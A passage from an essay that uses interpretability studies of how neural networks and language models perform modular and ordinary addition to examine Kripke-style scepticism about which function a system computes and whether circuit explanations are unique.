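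The question of what the inputs stand for is more troubling. The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, not as a numeral. One entry is 1 and the rest are 0, and the network's developers decided which position stands for 68. Suppose we read every input and output as double the usual number, again modulo 113. Then 68 + 57 = 12 becomes 23 + 1 = 24, and every sum remains correct. The explanation in terms of circles also still works, with frequency 7 in place of 14 and similar changes to the other frequencies.

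The whole table can also be read as multiplication if the input we usually read as n stands for the remainder when 4ⁿ is divided by 227. The entry 2 + 3 = 5 then becomes 16 × 64 = 116, which is correct modulo 227. The same holds throughout the table, because multiplying powers of 4 adds their exponents and 4¹¹³ leaves a remainder of 1. A slide rule similarly multiplies by adding lengths, and it could be used to add if its scales were replaced with ordinary rulers.

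Each of these readings stays the same for all inputs, so whoever applies it isn't doing the network's computing case by case. The complete table fixes the structure of the operation but not whether it is addition or multiplication, just as a logic gate's voltages left open whether the gate computes AND or OR. The developers' labels settle which operation the network computes. This network is about as close as anyone has come to the case of the surgeon who finds an adding circuit in a speaker's brain, and it suggests that even the surgeon would need to know what the circuit's inputs stood for.

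### Arithmetic inside language models

There are too many possible sums to test a language model on all of them, so an account of how it adds would be more valuable than test results. Three studies give rather different accounts, each based on deleting or replacing some of a network's internal numbers and observing how its answers change. These interventions provide stronger evidence than the residue probes of Barman and colleagues, which only read the numbers.

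In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an older language model with about 1.5 billion weights. After further training on sums of two numbers up to 260, it got 99.74% of the sums held out of its training right. For 15 + 93, some parts of the model raise the scores of all numbers near 108, and others raise the scores of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. The researchers call the patterns behind this Fourier features, after the mathematical method of breaking a pattern into waves. Long waves give the approximate size of the answer, and short ones pick out the exact number. Accuracy fell to 5.94% when the researchers filtered out the long waves throughout the model, and to 27.08% when they filtered out the short ones instead.

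The wrong answers also fitted this account. Removing the long waves from the model's ReLU-style layers produced errors of 10, 50 or 100, usually with the right last digit. Removing the short waves from its attention layers produced errors of less than 6.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a less orderly mechanism in Meta's Llama3-8B. The researchers found many units that each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of suitable answers. For instance, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, which helps the model give 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems to which it applied dropped by 29% on average, from an initial 95%. The model could still answer many of these problems because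 several unrelated heuristics apply to each one.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, examined a close relative, Llama-3.1-8B, and found something more like a general procedure. To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses circles, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit numbers in base ten, and not 12, which would suit months. Switching off 28 units in one layer cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. With those 28 units kept and all the others in that layer switched off, accuracy was still 86%.

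They also moved part of the model's internal state from one problem to another. When they moved it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved it from the question about August into a sum, the model tended to answer 14. This is good evidence that the same mechanism serves both tasks, although the study covers only one model and does not explain how the model turns 14 into February.

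The second and third accounts conflict less than they seem to. Two of the 28 units respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues treat them as part of a circle with period 2, but on the other account each could count as a heuristic. Adding up many small contributions can also be an algorithm. The two accounts really differ over how far the units work together as a system. The transfer between sums and months suggests a more unified system than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies, but Nikankin and colleagues looked at many more layers and at all four arithmetical operations. They also acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, so the model's own divisions may be different.

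### Several explanations of one network

Even for modular addition, researchers dispute the usual assumption that there is only one algorithm to find inside a network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method just described, which they call the clock. The other kind had fixed attention, which made it hard to multiply coordinates, and seemed to use a different method, the pizza.

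The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers' points. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and both halfway points lie on the line from 3 to 9. The sum can therefore be worked out from the line the halfway point is on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The centre is halfway between 1 and 7 and also between 2 and 8, though the sums are different. Networks make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the second network to one circle, a formula for the pizza method accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and a formula for the clock method accounted for about 75%.

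More recently, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained circuits in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studying groups of units together instead of one at a time. They conclude that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm with geometrically equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a shared procedure at a more abstract level, despite differences in the details. The dispute may partly be about how much two procedures can differ and still count as the same. Column addition starting from the units digit is the same procedure on paper and on a blackboard, but people might disagree about whether it is the same on an abacus. Both kinds of network can compute addition modulo 59 whether or not the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, so the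 sceptic gains no new candidate for the function.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) present a harder case, in which a single network has rival explanations. The network computes exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute the function. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly when run alone. On average, they found about 536 consistent ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates, or 45,543 across all the circuits. They also tested two ways of building exclusive or from simpler gates. Both matched the network's internal behaviour perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto the network.

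Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, and the competing explanations of how a network computes it fit all four. So there can be thousands of accounts of how a network computes a function even when everyone agrees which function it is. Larger networks had more of these explanations, and no network in the main experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one, though training a network on several tasks at once reduced their number.

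Some of this multiplicity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a tiny example in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the network's answers, so the smallest-circuit rule doesn't settle which one to pick. But if the input is 0 and an experimenter sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, whereas it would stay 0 if only B mattered. This test supports the account that includes both units. The ambiguity arose because each single-unit account left out half of the mechanism, all of which can be read from the network's file.

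Newer results on larger models are mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little in common can be faithful to the same behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique, but finds that the alternative circuits it tested are not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of units in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) followed a series of language models through training and found that individual components could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

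Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. For many purposes they are surely right. An engineer who wants to remove a fault can use any account that correctly predicts what will happen when she changes a weight. Uniqueness matters more to someone who hopes to learn from the mechanism which rule the network is really following, because the evidence must then rule out the other accounts.

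### Predicting from a mechanism

Knowing a network's mechanism lets us make predictions that we could not make from a record of its answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the modular-addition network's loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the pairs left out of training, so its behaviour showed no progress. But when Nanda and colleagues kept only the five important frequencies in its scores, they saw its performance improve well before it began to answer new pairs correctly. (They knew which frequencies to keep because they had already studied the finished network.) Similarly, if we know that a network uses the pizza method, we know to look for mistakes on pairs whose two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle.

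In Llama-3.1-8B, the mechanism points to a departure from addition that resembles quus more closely. The numbers 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so if nothing else in the model supplied the hundreds, we should expect it to confuse numbers that differ by exactly 100. When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal state from a question about months into a sum, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, an error nobody could have inferred from a list of correct answers about the calendar. They suggest that the model never needs to track hundreds when it works with months.

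The mechanism can also show at what stage an answer went wrong. Llama-3.1-8B often fails on questions such as what month is twenty months after October. When its internal state from a wrongly answered month question was inserted into an addition problem, the model still produced the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of trials. In those cases, the model seems to have added correctly and gone wrong in converting the total to a month. The experiment gives some basis for distinguishing competence from performance in a machine, which is hard to do from outputs alone.

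These predictions still rest on finite evidence. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit, and that an explanation can look faithful on those examples but fail on others. Feucht and colleagues used sums of numbers up to 100, and Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000, which Llama3-8B receives as single tokens. Longer numbers are split into several tokens, so the same mechanism may not apply to them. This is an ordinary inductive worry that more experiments can address. It is more specific than the worry about quus because the split into several tokens is a known physical difference that gives us a reason to expect a change at that boundary.

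The account of how a network adds is harder to use against the sceptic. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding proposes that a language model can have tacit knowledge of a rule, which means that a structure inside the model causes its behaviour to fit the rule, even though the rule isn't written down anywhere in the model. On this view, tacit knowledge is more than conformity because it lets us predict the effects of interfering with the structure. But Budding grants that how we can describe the structure's content depends partly on an observer who wants to explain the system. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the modular-addition network as representing numbers as rotations. The rotations are in the weights, but if we read the network as multiplying, the same rotations represent powers of 4.

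The experimenters also rely on addition when they look for a mechanism. To find the circles in Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues fitted formulas to recover waves such as sin(2π(a + b)/10) from the model's internal numbers, which required them to supply the correct value of a + b for every example. They could easily have failed, so their success is evidence about the model. But suppose another team had used "+" to mean a version of quus that differs from addition only when one of the numbers is above 1,000. For the numbers in the experiment, that team would have supplied the same values, found the same 28 units, and reported a mechanism for quaddition. Experiments with numbers above 1,000 could show which team's account better predicts the model's answers, but not which function the model ought to compute.
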